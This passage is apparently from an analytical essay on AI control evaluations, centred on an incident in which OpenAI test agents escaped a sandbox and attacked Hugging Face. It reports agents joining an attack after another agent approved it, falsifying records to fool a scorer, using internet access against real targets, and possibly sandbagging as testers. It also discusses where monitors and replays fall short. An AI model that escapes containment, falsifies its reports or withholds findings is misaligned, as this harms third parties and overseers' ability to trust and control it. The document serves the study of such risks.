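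Many agents also acquired the goal of attacking Hugging Face while they were working. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted its approval. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A red team that instructs its attacker to cause harm from the start learns what the attacker can do, but not whether other agents would draw an agent with an innocent task into an attack.

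### Why the incident does not measure the red team's shortfall

The investigation did not show that the agents were scheming. They discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, and the heavy activity that caused the outage on 4 July was conspicuous. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions. However, every falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was a small trial, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. An evaluator should still compare transcripts with records the attacker cannot alter, since an attacker able to falsify transcripts could make a successful attack look like a failed one.

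The incident also did not test OpenAI's full safeguards. The company had switched off filters that block hacking and was not running its monitors for written reasoning on these evaluations. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software.

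We cannot estimate T, the real adversary's success rate, from the July incident because the agents were not known to be scheming and many safeguards were absent. A scheming model might have done better by avoiding attention, or worse if the missing safeguards had been running. We also cannot estimate U, the unaided red team's success rate, because OpenAI has not said how hard its earlier testers tried to escape from the sandbox.

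This was also a single event in a test that asked agents to hack software, so agents doing other work might behave differently. There may be more cases to study. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California's attorney general had alleged, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If OpenAI published comparable details of each incident, including what earlier tests had found, evaluators could begin to estimate how often such tests miss a problem.

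### Using the strongest models to test containment

OpenAI first expanded its monitoring. By late August, it required monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. It also began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

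Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the July activity. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI would catch the same attack sooner, but weaker evidence about the next attack, because agents in a replay cannot change their behaviour in response to the monitor.

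On 20 September, another research model got limited internet access while trying to identify the author of a blog post. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as planned and staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later. A control evaluation of a monitor should therefore continue until the attacker has stopped, since an alert alone does not prevent harm.

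OpenAI paused its frontier training and restarted it on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company also directed AI agents to attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. According to Diario TI, OpenAI gave these agents code and configuration details, along with objectives such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described teams of the company's strongest models continuously testing its containment.

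The testing agents are capable, know how the defence works and can search for longer than a small group of people could, which is a substantial improvement in skill and scale. After July, OpenAI reduced the number of services connecting its training environment to the outside, keeping some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of those that remained. OpenAI says it has since issued patches and tightened its network restrictions, although Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

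A test of the sandbox boundary can be useful even if the red team's assigned goal differs from a real agent's motive. An agent that wants answers and one that wants to understand its scorer both have to leave the sandbox if what they want is outside, so testing the boundary can protect against both. Such a test does not help when the agent can cause harm using access it is supposed to have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses a cyber evaluation in which the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it against real targets outside their task. A red team assigned to break out of that environment would have been testing for a different failure.

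The testers might also sandbag. They reported some flaws but may have withheld others. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem because GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped them analyse the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from it but could not rule them out. OpenAI could plant a known flaw in an isolated copy and see whether the testers report it, but testers that reported it could still be concealing another.

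No success rate for the containment tests appears to be public. The phrase "almost every one" leaves out how many services the agents attacked, how many attempts they made and how often an attack worked when repeated. OpenAI has published success rates for a different safeguard in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers trying to extract a model's private reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Similar figures for containment, before and after the repairs, would let outsiders judge how much the repairs helped against those agents.

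Stronger red teams would not show how often ordinary agents try to escape. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI acknowledges that results from AI auditors depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. To estimate how often agents try to escape, an evaluator has to give them ordinary tasks, including some impossible ones, without instructing them to attack, and see what they do.

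OpenAI's later ExploitGym test was of this kind, and it showed a hundredfold reduction. If the same reduction applied to the earlier example of one agent in 5,000, the rate would fall to one in 500,000, and the chance of at least one case among 20,000 agents would fall from 98% to about 4%. But the test used a situation that OpenAI already knew was dangerous, and an agent that recognised it as a test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

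According to ITPro, Apollo Research is due to work inside OpenAI, assessing whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect them.
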